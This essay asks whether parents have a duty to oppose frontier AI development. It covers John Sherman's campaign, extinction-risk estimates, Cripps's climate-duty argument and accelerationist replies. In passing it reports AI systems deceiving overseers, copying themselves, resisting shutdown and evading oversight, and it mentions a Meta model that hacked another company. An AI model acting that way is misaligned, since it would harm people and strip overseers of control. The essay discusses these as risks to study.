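# Do Parents Owe It to Their Children to Oppose Frontier AI Development?

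## John Sherman's appeal to parents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier development means building stronger ones. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of this work. Critics, including some of the companies' own researchers, describe the competition as a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. Some of these critics think such a system could kill everyone.

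A few campaigners argue from this fear that parents have a duty to resist frontier development, because it endangers their children's lives and nobody consented to the danger on the children's behalf. Philosophers call this a special duty, meaning one that a person owes to particular people because of a relationship, as a parent does to a child. Many of these campaigners want a pause, which here means a halt, by agreement or by law, to building stronger frontier models until developers meet stated safety conditions. Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good, and some add that children stand to gain most from faster progress.

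The American podcaster John Sherman is a prominent advocate of the view that parents owe it to their children to oppose frontier AI development. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how dangerous that development is, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all humans. Researchers often use the looser term "p(doom)". Some mean literal extinction, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Both groups worry about people using powerful AI to make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure, and about AI systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Many expect the danger to grow sharply if AI begins to improve AI faster than humans can follow.

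The subject reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him in public. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios also collected older estimates:

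| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within a decade |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure; much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "doom" |

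None of these figures is a measurement. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, and LeCun agrees but draws a far calmer conclusion from that. The figures also refer to different outcomes, so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are not estimates of the same thing. A parent can still learn from the table that several people who know the technology well think the chance is far from negligible, and that at least one equally eminent researcher thinks they are badly wrong.

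Some readers took Hubinger's statement for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That suspicion is harder to apply to Coxon, who told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His more than 100 million views are not evidence that he is right or wrong. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how repeated exposure alone can make a belief seem plausible, whether or not it is true. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their request is a better sign of how widely insiders share the concern, though it did not endorse any particular probability of extinction.

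According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This judgment is compatible with Hubinger's figure, which covers the next ten years. But it becomes less reassuring with each stronger model, so the parental argument concerns building new models more than using existing ones.

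### From television news to the AI Risk Network

Sherman was an investigative television reporter from 1998 to 2010 and won a Peabody Award, then ran Storyfarm, a video agency in Baltimore. In March 2023 he read an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher of AI risk, that called for shutting down frontier development. Sherman, who describes himself as an optimist and "a lover of technology", said the article changed his outlook more than he had thought possible (Brockel Press, *John Sherman literally everyone on Earth will die that's what he wrote*, 2023). That autumn he started *For Humanity*, a podcast solely about human extinction from AI.

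Sherman spoke about his children from early on in his appeal. In a talk to programmers near Philadelphia in the spring of 2024, he said that extinction could come in two to ten years and that he feared for his children's lives, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *An A.I. Expert Came to Town*. In one of his scenarios, an AI hired people over the internet to mix chemicals that would gas everyone else. The magazine's reporter found the talk compelling but too speculative to be fully convincing. Sherman and his co-founder Louis Berman named their funding body Dads Against AGI (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most mental work). Its fundraising appeal presents Sherman as the father of twins who is in the fight "for one reason", to save his children's lives. The money was to pay for advertising aimed at parents and others who seldom hear warnings about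 AI. Sherman was also making short videos on unrelated subjects that ended with a warning about AI.

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired John Sherman to reach the general public. In its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the Center promised new podcasts that would draw on humor and "parental instinct". In his own statement, Sherman said more bluntly that extinction is "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The Center said his podcast had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months, but Sherman was raising money for advertisements to increase that number, so it is a poor guide to how many parents he had persuaded.

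The job did not last, and the available account of how it ended is second-hand. *dirk's quick takes*, a forum post, relays a tweet by Liron Shapira, who hosts a weekly show with Sherman. According to Shapira, the Center fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the size of the risk. Commenters on the post could only guess at the Center's reasoning, and they disagreed about the remark. One thought it came perilously close to inciting violence because unstable people might be listening. Another replied that it contained no call for violence. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, formerly of Robinhood and Meta, as its head of public engagement.

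Sherman now leads the AI Risk Network, a media project of his nonprofit GuardRailNow. One of its shows, *Unsafe Mode*, offers safety steps for families. In the network's funding appeal, *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, his staff reported receiving just under $200,000, including $160,000 from the Center for AI Safety. They argue that people who understand the danger will demand regulation and that leaders will respond. On his personal fundraising page, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, Sherman combines the appeal to families with a complaint that "the public is being left out of the conversation".

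By 2026 Sherman had become less confident that awareness and legislation would be enough. That March he traveled to Brussels for a gathering of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a pause. He said there that most of the public agreed with the movement but almost nobody was turning up. He and Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI debated whether to talk about extinction directly or to begin with the harms AI products already do, which for children include harmful chatbot conversations and weaker learning. According to the episode notes for The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, Sherman thought that laws and treaties alone would not save anyone and that campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business. Notes to another episode of the show from early 2026 list local resistance, legal liability and pressure from investors as ways to do this.

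### The argument in steps

Sherman made his sharpest appeal to parents in December 2023, in an episode called "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk". After months of hearing from technologists, he wanted to hear from ordinary mothers. In his episode notes, which appear in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, he writes that young men in the technology industry believe they have parents' authorization to "toy with killing our children" and those children's unborn children, but that they "do not have this authorization."

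He argues as a broadcaster, in slogans and interviews, so any numbered version is a reconstruction. A fair one would run:

1. Parents must protect their children from grave danger.
2. Frontier AI development is a grave danger to their children.
3. Nobody consented to that danger on the children's behalf.
4. Opposition can reduce the danger.
5. So parents ought to oppose frontier AI development.

Premise 1 is a moral claim. Few people would deny it, though they may well disagree about how much it demands of a parent who also has a job and a household to run.

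Premise 2 is mostly factual, but the word "grave" requires a moral judgment about how probable a child's death must be before the word applies. In May 2026, Sherman presented his evidence to Elena Schlossberg, who has fought data centers in Virginia for 12 years and had not heard the case before. He told her that the companies say their models could cause extinction, that leading scientists agree, and that the developers admit they neither fully understand nor control what they are building. He added his own argument that a system designed to learn and explore, and vastly more intelligent than its overseers, will not stay inside the limits they set. Schlossberg doubted that AI would become self-aware, but thought it could make mistakes fast enough, and on a large enough scale, to end humankind anyway. A month earlier, the filmmaker Daniel Roher had objected that such an intelligent system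 might just as well turn out to be a benevolent guide.

Roher's point counts against certainty, and Sherman sounds close to certain. In the same conversation he gave his p(doom) as 75–80%, on a timeline of two to five years. Neither the testimony nor the argument about curiosity supports a number that high, and it is far above Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates. His earlier dates also call for some caution. In 2023 he was telling listeners that AI could kill everyone "in as soon as 2 years", a claim worded so that no number of years without a catastrophe could disprove it. But his appeal doesn't depend on the high figure. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe, and few parents would put a child on such a plane. The danger is grave if an estimate of around 10% is credible,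 but if LeCun is right, the premise fails however confident Sherman is.

It is hardly in dispute that, as Premise 3 says, no company asked parents before training its models. The premise also makes a moral claim, that the companies needed to ask, which raises the question of whose permission would have counted. A surgeon needs a parent's consent to operate on a child, but a government licenses a power station without consulting each family downwind. Sherman has appealed to both kinds of permission. In 2023 he spoke of parents' authorization. In April 2026, on The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots*, he supported a moratorium on new data centers partly because it would show that accelerationists lack the public's unconditional consent. If the public's consent is what counts, a legislature could in principle give it over the objections of individual parents. The idea of consenting on a child's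 behalf also fits families with younger children better than Sherman's, since his twins were already in college, and old enough to refuse for themselves, when he appealed for funds as their father.

The unborn are a harder case. They can't consent to anything, and a person-affecting view holds that an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we do. On this view, children who may never be born have no complaint if they never are.

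Parents could have a duty to protect their children even without the premise about consent. They must get their children away from a flood, for example, though nobody's consent is at issue. In the case of AI, the lack of consent gives parents a complaint against particular people and an answer to a developer who says the gamble is worth taking for everyone.

Premise 4 makes a factual claim, and Sherman's evidence for it is mostly local. He argues that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops a data center, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. Lichtenberg cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But blocking a site lowers extinction risk only if it slows the development of stronger models, and the company may build in the next county or a rival may take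 its place. The premise is also about opposition in general, so it leaves open how much one more parent adds, a problem familiar from writing about parents and climate change.

The conclusion doesn't define "oppose", and a danger this large could seem to justify almost anything. That alarmed some commenters on Sherman's dismissal. But he asks little of most parents. When the Center for AI Safety hired him, he said that people who can talk about AI risk at home are already part of the solution.

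Representative Brad Sherman of California, who is not the podcaster John Sherman, also accepts the danger but wants something other than a halt. In a commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles, on June 14, 2026, he told graduates that theirs may be the first generation to decide whether the human species survives, and asked them, not parents, to act (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). He thinks a pause is unlikely because of the money involved and the fear that China would carry on alone. He joked that the six-month break Elon Musk and others requested in 2023 "lasted six minutes". His own bill would fund research on a monitor, which he calls a small box on top of the big box, that would watch an AI system for self-awareness, ambition and a survival instinct and prevent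 them from developing. He also suggested the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for international control, and spent much of the speech on genetic engineering, which he fears for similar reasons.

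## Parents' duties and the comparison with climate change

Philosophers have examined whether a danger to children obliges their parents to campaign against it, mostly in connection with climate change. The fullest treatment is *Do Parents Have a Special Duty to Mitigate Climate Change?* (2017), by the political theorist Elizabeth Cripps. She concludes that parents do have such a duty, but she rejects the reason most people would give for it. That reason applies better to AI than to climate change.

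### Cripps's argument

Most philosophers agree that parents must care for their children and prepare them for adult life. Cripps adds that parents must also protect, where they can, the conditions their children will need as adults to stay healthy, form close relationships and run their own lives. Suppose a harmless drug given at age six prevents a dangerous disease at 40. A parent who could give the drug but doesn't has failed the child. In her 2023 book *Parenting on Earth*, Cripps compares parents who ignore the state of the world to people reading bedtime stories in a burning house. The fact that governments ought to be putting out the fire doesn't excuse them. Monash Lens' review of the book, *What makes a good parent?*, gives the example of a child on a scooter heading for a hole in the pavement. The council should have filled the hole, but the parent still has to stop the child.

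No parent can stop climate change alone, so Cripps describes the duty as a shared one. She imagines several fathers stranded for years with their children in a place without schools. None of them knows enough to educate his child, but together they could teach all the children. A father on his own could say that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. When the fathers can cooperate, he loses that excuse, at least until he has tried to get the others to join in. He owes that effort to his own child, and the other children also benefit.

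Cripps thinks the threat climate change poses to children's lives and health is not enough to show that parents must fight it, because many affluent parents could protect their own children privately, for example by paying for them to live away from the worst-hit areas. She also cites projections that adaptation, meaning measures that limit the damage from warming, could keep serious health risks in Europe and North America at medium or lower until well into the second half of the century. These parents could therefore do their duty to their own children without cutting anyone's emissions.

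She therefore bases the duty on less direct harms. People's lives go badly when their children suffer, and by 2080–2100 today's children may have children of their own whom adaptation can only partly protect. Today's children would have to choose between exposing a family to that danger and not having one. They will also be moral agents, and some will find it agonizing to live among desperate people whom they can never do enough to help. In the book she imagines a child at age 50, living in a beautiful sealed dome while everyone outside starves, and doubts that any parent wants that. On a more speculative argument, parents owe protection directly to their later descendants because they helped bring them into existence.

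Cripps argues that the duty falls mainly on affluent parents, ends where it would require unreasonable sacrifice, and can be met by joining existing campaigns. She draws no conclusion about what parents should do once all their other duties of justice are counted. By 2023 she had become more pessimistic about parents' ability to protect their children privately, telling Virgi (2023), in an interview also titled *Parenting on Earth*, that parents "can no longer protect our own children individually". According to Monash Lens, she considers activism the most important of the duties in her book, ahead of changing the family's habits and raising environmentally aware children. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (Placani, 2024) criticizes Cripps's wider theory of climate responsibility, arguing that its own premises support a primary duty on each person to cut emissions.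 That would add to what parents must do without removing the duty to organize.

### What carries over to AI

The obvious argument about climate change failed because parents can use money to protect their own children, for example by moving them away from a flooding coast. That objection has no force against extinction, since money can't protect a child from an AI system that kills everyone. Cripps considered a similar case, runaway warming, in a footnote. She wrote that the shared duty follows if parents must insure their children against even fairly small risks of catastrophe. She thought the idea had potential but did not pursue it. Sherman's argument depends on a very similar idea, and at Hubinger's figure of 10% the risk would not be small.

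Her other arguments matter less if AI causes extinction, because there would be no unjust world for today's children to live in and no grandchildren for them to grieve over. Those arguments would be strong again if AI caused a lasting disaster that some people survived.

The comparison is weakest on evidence. Cripps could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches levels of confidence to its findings and whose main conclusions climate scientists broadly accept. Estimates of extinction risk from AI run from negligible to near certainty, and there is no accepted method for choosing among them. Cripps excuses only parents who cannot get accurate information about the climate, which she says has been widely available since at least 1990. A parent who has read both Hinton and LeCun and sides with LeCun is in a different position from someone who denies climate change, but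 may still not be certain that LeCun is right. If that parent gives Hinton's estimate of 10–20% just a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise assumes no danger, they should still put the risk at 2–4%, well above most of the dangers parents already guard against.

Climate change gets worse over decades. People can see it happening, and a little less warming means a little less harm. But an AI catastrophe could be sudden and total, leaving nobody to learn from it, which is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. If no catastrophe happened, though, campaigners would have trouble knowing whether they had prevented one.

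The remedies also differ. Cripps cites estimates that cutting emissions and preparing infrastructure for a warmer world would cost 1–2% of GDP, and a country that gives up coal can still have electricity. A pause in frontier AI development offers no such substitute for what stronger models would have done, which might include curing children who are ill now. A parent would have to count that loss against a pause.

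### Whether one parent makes a difference

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and finds none he can defend. He argues that global warming will happen with or without one drive taken for fun in a car that burns a lot of fuel, and he likens the drive to pouring a quart of water into a flood. But he still thinks citizens have political duties. For example, they have no duty to repair an unsafe public bridge, or even to fill one crack in it, but they must urge the government to repair it. Sherman mostly asks parents for this kind of urging, so Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does not weaken his case.

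Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, argues that the exception for politics is unjustified. A protest would have been just as effective with one person fewer. Political action also takes more effort than it seems to, because voting usefully requires study. In a 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans knew what cap-and-trade was. Freiman concludes that if futility excuses the Sunday driver, it also excuses the citizen who stays out of politics. He takes no position on whether it excuses either.

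The philosopher Mark Budolfson tried to distinguish a duty to change one's own behavior from a duty to support collective action, using the example of a stampede. Anyone who stops running will be trampled, but each runner holds a button, and if more than half press it, everyone falls safely asleep. It seems that the runners have to press the button but don't have to stop running. Freiman replies that the example leaves out the odds that one press matters. He adds that pressing takes a second, while informed political participation takes hours or days. He doubts that anyone would have to press the button if doing so took a whole Saturday and had a one-in-60-million chance of working.

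His odds come from work on American elections. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies the chance that a voter's state is needed for victory by the chance that the state is tied in that case. For 2008, the result was about one in 60 million for the average voter and one in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter. Unlike Freiman, people who reason by expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) don't think such odds make voting pointless. Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* points out that a decisive vote affects 300 million people. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of them, the total is $30 billion, and a one-in-10-million chance of securing it is worth $3,000. The voter's own share of that is a thousandth of a cent, and the rest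 goes to other people.

Freiman would reply that it is permissible to ignore tiny chances. He says people may spend a weekend at the beach instead of studying candidates, just as they may buy gum instead of a lottery ticket for an environmental charity. The lottery ticket is a poor comparison because lottery tickets usually return less, on average, than they cost. The beach weekend is a better comparison, especially for parents, who could spend it with their children.

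The same reasoning applies to a parent who campaigns against frontier AI development. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose one parent's effort has a one-in-10-million chance of bringing about a policy, and the policy would cut extinction risk by one percentage point. The gain to that parent's own child is

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one in a billion. The policy would protect every other child as well. If there are roughly 2.4 billion children, the expected gain is 2.4 billion × 1/1,000,000,000, or about 2.4 lives.

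A parent who would pay $100 to spare a child a one-in-100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay one cent for a one-in-a-billion reduction. Even if parents count their own child a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's, the total benefit to the 2.4 billion other children is far larger, so on this reckoning the case for campaigning rests almost entirely on the benefit to those other children.

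The result also depends heavily on the first number:

| Chance that one parent's effort is decisive | Gain to own child | Expected lives among 2.4 billion children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 2.4 |
| 1 in 60 million | 1 in 6 billion | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0024 |

A parent can't work out the expected effect of their own action by dividing a movement's success by its membership. Budolfson argues that the expected effect of one person's action need not equal the average effect of everyone's. If a bill is certain to fail, or certain to pass, one more letter to a legislator achieves almost nothing, however much all the letters achieve together. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a policy backfires. If a pause caused more children's deaths than it prevented, the expected gain would be negative.

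If the duty is shared, as Cripps argues, we can instead count what parents achieve together. If together they can secure the policy, each child's risk falls by one in 100, which any parent would think worth a great deal of effort. But a movement of millions doesn't need any particular member, unlike the stranded fathers, who need each other's particular knowledge. In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson tries to explain why each person should still help. He defends what he calls the activist's perspective, on which people who can solve a problem together ought to, and so each has some obligation to help, at least when the chance of success is high enough. On his account, people have a duty to do something when it matters morally and they would do it if they cared as much as morality can demand of them. If parents who cared that much would together stop the danger, they share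 a duty to stop it, even though none could do so alone. For AI, it is doubtful that the chance of success is high enough, because a pause would need governments to agree and rivals to comply. A parent who thinks that hopeless has less reason to join in than one who thinks it merely difficult.

### What parenthood adds

An adult without children could do the same calculation and get the same 2.4 lives. If that result is what makes campaigning a duty, then parents have the duty because they can help, and being a parent seems to add little.

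Cripps replies that someone can have two duties to do the same thing. Everyone may owe children a livable future, but parents also owe it to their own children, which makes them "doubly required" to act. She thinks parents may therefore be morally required to do more than others. They would also still have a duty to protect their own children if people owed nothing to strangers, or if most people were never going to do their part.

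The second duty adds only the one cent if we count what one parent changes, but a good deal more if we count what parents can do together. The larger figure holds only for someone who accepts that a person can owe a share of an effort that would succeed or fail without them. Parents have sometimes succeeded by organizing. In the 1980s, Black mothers in Texarkana learned that their homes stood on toxic waste, and they protested until Congress organized a buy-out. But there were few of them, and they were protecting their own families from a danger on their own street, so each had far better odds of making a difference than a parent campaigning for a global pause.

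A duty of either kind has to leave room for the rest of a parent's life. Cripps warns against becoming like Mrs. Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is so busy with good causes that she neglects her own children. A duty to spend a few hours a month opposing frontier AI development would be easier to defend than a duty to change careers.

### Consent, and children not yet conceived

Sherman complains that nobody consented to the danger on children's behalf, but a lack of consent can't by itself make a risk wrong. Children consent to almost none of the risks that adults take for them. Parents drive them on highways and move them to cities with dirty air. Strangers also put them at risk. Freiman notes that a licensed pilot may fly a helicopter for fun, despite a tiny chance of crashing into a school assembly. In Justice Everywhere's *Why it can be OK to have kids in the climate emergency*,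 Cripps observes that people could do barely anything if morality forbade every act with a small risk of causing devastation.

Permission to impose a risk matters more as the risk grows. A pilot may fly over a school because a crash is so unlikely, but nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of hitting it. When parents take a risk with a child, they have usually considered the child's interests, and the child often benefits. A company building frontier models weighs the risk itself and stands to profit from the result. If the danger is as low as LeCun believes, the company resembles the pilot. If it is as high as Hubinger believes, the company needs permission from someone entitled to speak for the people it endangers.

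Individual parents can't give or refuse that permission for everybody. One mother may reject the risk, while another, whose son has an incurable illness, may want to take it as soon as possible. Both children would die in an extinction, and a pause would delay any cure for either of them, so neither mother can decide for her own child without deciding for the other's. This suggests that the decision should be made publicly, with a parent's objection carrying weight but not amounting to a veto.

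Children who have not yet been conceived raise a different difficulty, the non-identity problem, which philosophers associate above all with Derek Parfit. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, Gheaus illustrates it with her flight from Romania to Germany to meet her son's father. If she had gone on foot, she would have arrived weeks later, and they would most likely have had a different child. Her son can't complain about the flight's pollution, because without the flight he would not exist. Large policies also change who meets whom and when, and so who is born. As long as later people have lives worth living, it is hard to say that an earlier policy wronged them.

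A pause would change who is born in this way, and extinction would prevent later births altogether. But a developer whose models endanger children alive today can't use either point as a defense, because those children's identities are already fixed. If the danger falls within Hubinger's ten years, a parent would be acting for those children.

Gheaus also argues that a good life includes the chance to raise children who can in turn raise their own, and so on without end. On this view, leaving today's children a world with an avoidable "expiry date" wrongs them, even if the end would come generations later. Applied to AI, her argument implies that gambling with humanity's distant future would wrong people who already exist.

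### Protecting children without opposing AI

The duty Cripps describes is to protect one's children, and parents can meet it in different ways. If schools vaccinate children for free, a parent only has to let the child take part. If they don't, the parent must pay for the vaccine or work with others to change the system. By the same reasoning, a parent who accepts that AI is dangerous could campaign for strict regulation or give money to safety research without wanting development to stop. Representative Brad Sherman's proposal for monitoring AI systems is one alternative to a halt.

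Opponents of frontier development can answthat these measures need more time than the race allows. According to Hubinger, Anthropic still lacks a plan for controlling superintelligence, and a pause would give researchers more time to find one. But a pause that bound only the more careful companies could give the lead to less careful ones. Arguing from a duty to protect children to a duty to oppose frontier AI therefore requires evidence that a pause would be enforceable and would lower the risk more than the alternatives would. Parents who look into this honestly may disagree, and those who decide that regulation would protect children better meet their duty by working for it.

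The duty does not license violence either, however large the danger. Cripps distinguishes between contributing to a combined harm, which nearly everyone does, and seriously harming a particular person. She writes that you must not bash an innocent person's head against a wall, even to save your own from the same treatment. Even if AI researchers are not innocent because they are gambling with children's lives, defending a child by force is justified only when the force is necessary and likely to work. An attack on a laboratory would certainly harm the people inside, while other companies would carry on and the public would turn against the campaign.

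## The claim that children gain most from fast AI development

A parent could accept a duty to protect children and conclude that it calls for faster AI development. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a well-known version of this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described developing and spreading AI as a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future". The advertising blog Adpulp reprinted the sentence in *The Valley's High Priests Want AI Allegiance and Adoption* and called it religion.

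Andreessen describes a general duty that everyone has, rather than a special duty of parents. But if he is right, a parent who campaigns for a pause is working against their own child.

### What accelerationists promise

Andreessen predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor that stayed with them as they grew up and gave them "the machine version of infinite love" (Fortune, 2023). Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), complained that he had not explained why this should come before clean water and food for the millions of children who lack them. Rich countries could pay for both, but anyone who cites a duty to children in general has cheaper and more certain ways to meet it.

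That October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, that any slowdown would cause deaths, and that a death is "a form of murder" if AI that was prevented from existing could have averted it. By that standard, a developer whose haste killed children would also be a murderer. Andreessen avoids this conclusion by denying the danger. On the website of his firm, a16z, he wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the researchers who fear extinction aren't predicting that machines will come alive. A chess program can find moves that its opponent would like to prevent without being alive.

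Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made similar promises on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects everyone to have a tutor "with a PhD in every subject", so that all students get the extra help that only some parents can now buy. He also expects new businesses, more jobs in the long run, and cures for all diseases well before the end of the century. He uses children as examples but never argues that we owe them fast AI development. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, warned that people who dwell on AI's possible harms may stop noticing its early benefits, though a parent could accept that advice and still want a pause.

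Zuckerberg's evidence is thin. He points to Biohub, the research organization he started with his wife, Priscilla Chan, whose models of cells and proteins help scientists design drugs. But a new drug still has to pass clinical trials before it reaches a sick child. He also reports that his eight-year-old daughter can, in an evening, write programs and make videos that would once have taken him months. She is hardly a typical pupil, and making a video with AI is not the same as learning. AI tutors and drug-design tools that work now would also keep working during a pause.

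Zuckerberg doesn't deny that superintelligence could endanger humanity. He proposes giving it to everyone, so that billions of AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. He admits that a self-improving system with a fraction of the world's computing power might become more capable than all the others combined. To prevent this, he wants companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. This plan relies on competing companies holding back the resources that would win them the race. He also reasons that if billions of people trust their agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But people often trust products that later turn out to be unsafe. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the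 biggest AI risk*, reported on the essay under a headline noting that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to help bring about a pause.

### AIs as our descendants

The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson extends the word "children" to AIs in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, because he says they will be descendants of our minds. He thinks recent progress in AI has set off an instinctive fear of the "other", and he describes the demand for totally aligned AI as one for permanent enslavement or mind control.

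This argument has some merit. Parents don't usually expect their grown children to keep all their values, and insisting on it would be bad parenting. But no parent would let an older child kill a younger one in the name of tolerance. Explaining why people are afraid also doesn't show that their fear is mistaken. Whatever we may owe to AIs, a parent has a special duty to a particular son or daughter, and a brilliant machine civilization would not make up for that child's death.

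Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a more extreme version of the view in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and took our place. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including artificial ones, and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they expect one built in a hurry to be a poor successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every human child for fuel and then covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares may be too confident about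 what such a system would want, but anyone who hopes AI will be a worthy successor to humanity needs some reason to expect that.

### Why a large future favors caution

Andreessen writes that our descendants will live in the stars and that the population could grow to 50 billion and far beyond. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that delay in reaching such a future wastes a vast amount of potential life. But he argued that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would eliminate a very long future that a delay would shorten only slightly.

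If humanity's future would last a billion years, each equally valuable, then cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that future. Even if the future would last only 10,000 years, the same cut would justify a delay of up to a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the older result more cautiously, as showing that very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster).

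Accelerationists can reply that waiting is dangerous too, since a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity before superintelligence could help prevent it. If other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, so it has to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) attempts to weigh these two dangers. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So a large future justifies waiting only as long as safety improves faster than other dangers add up, which is still a much more patient policy than Andreessen's.

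### When speed is worth the risk to people alive now

Future people can't easily complain about a delay that changes who gets born, because of the non-identity problem. An accelerationist may therefore prefer to argue from the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom develops this argument in his 2026 paper, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day.

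In his simplest model, people alive today have on average 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or ends aging, so that people of every age face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance of extinction, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on ending aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

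But "now or never" is a false choice, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and t comes to about eight months. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

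| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

If Bostrom assumes that people discount future years by 3% annually, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is slower than what Andreessen wants, but the pause comes much later than most campaigners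 have in mind.

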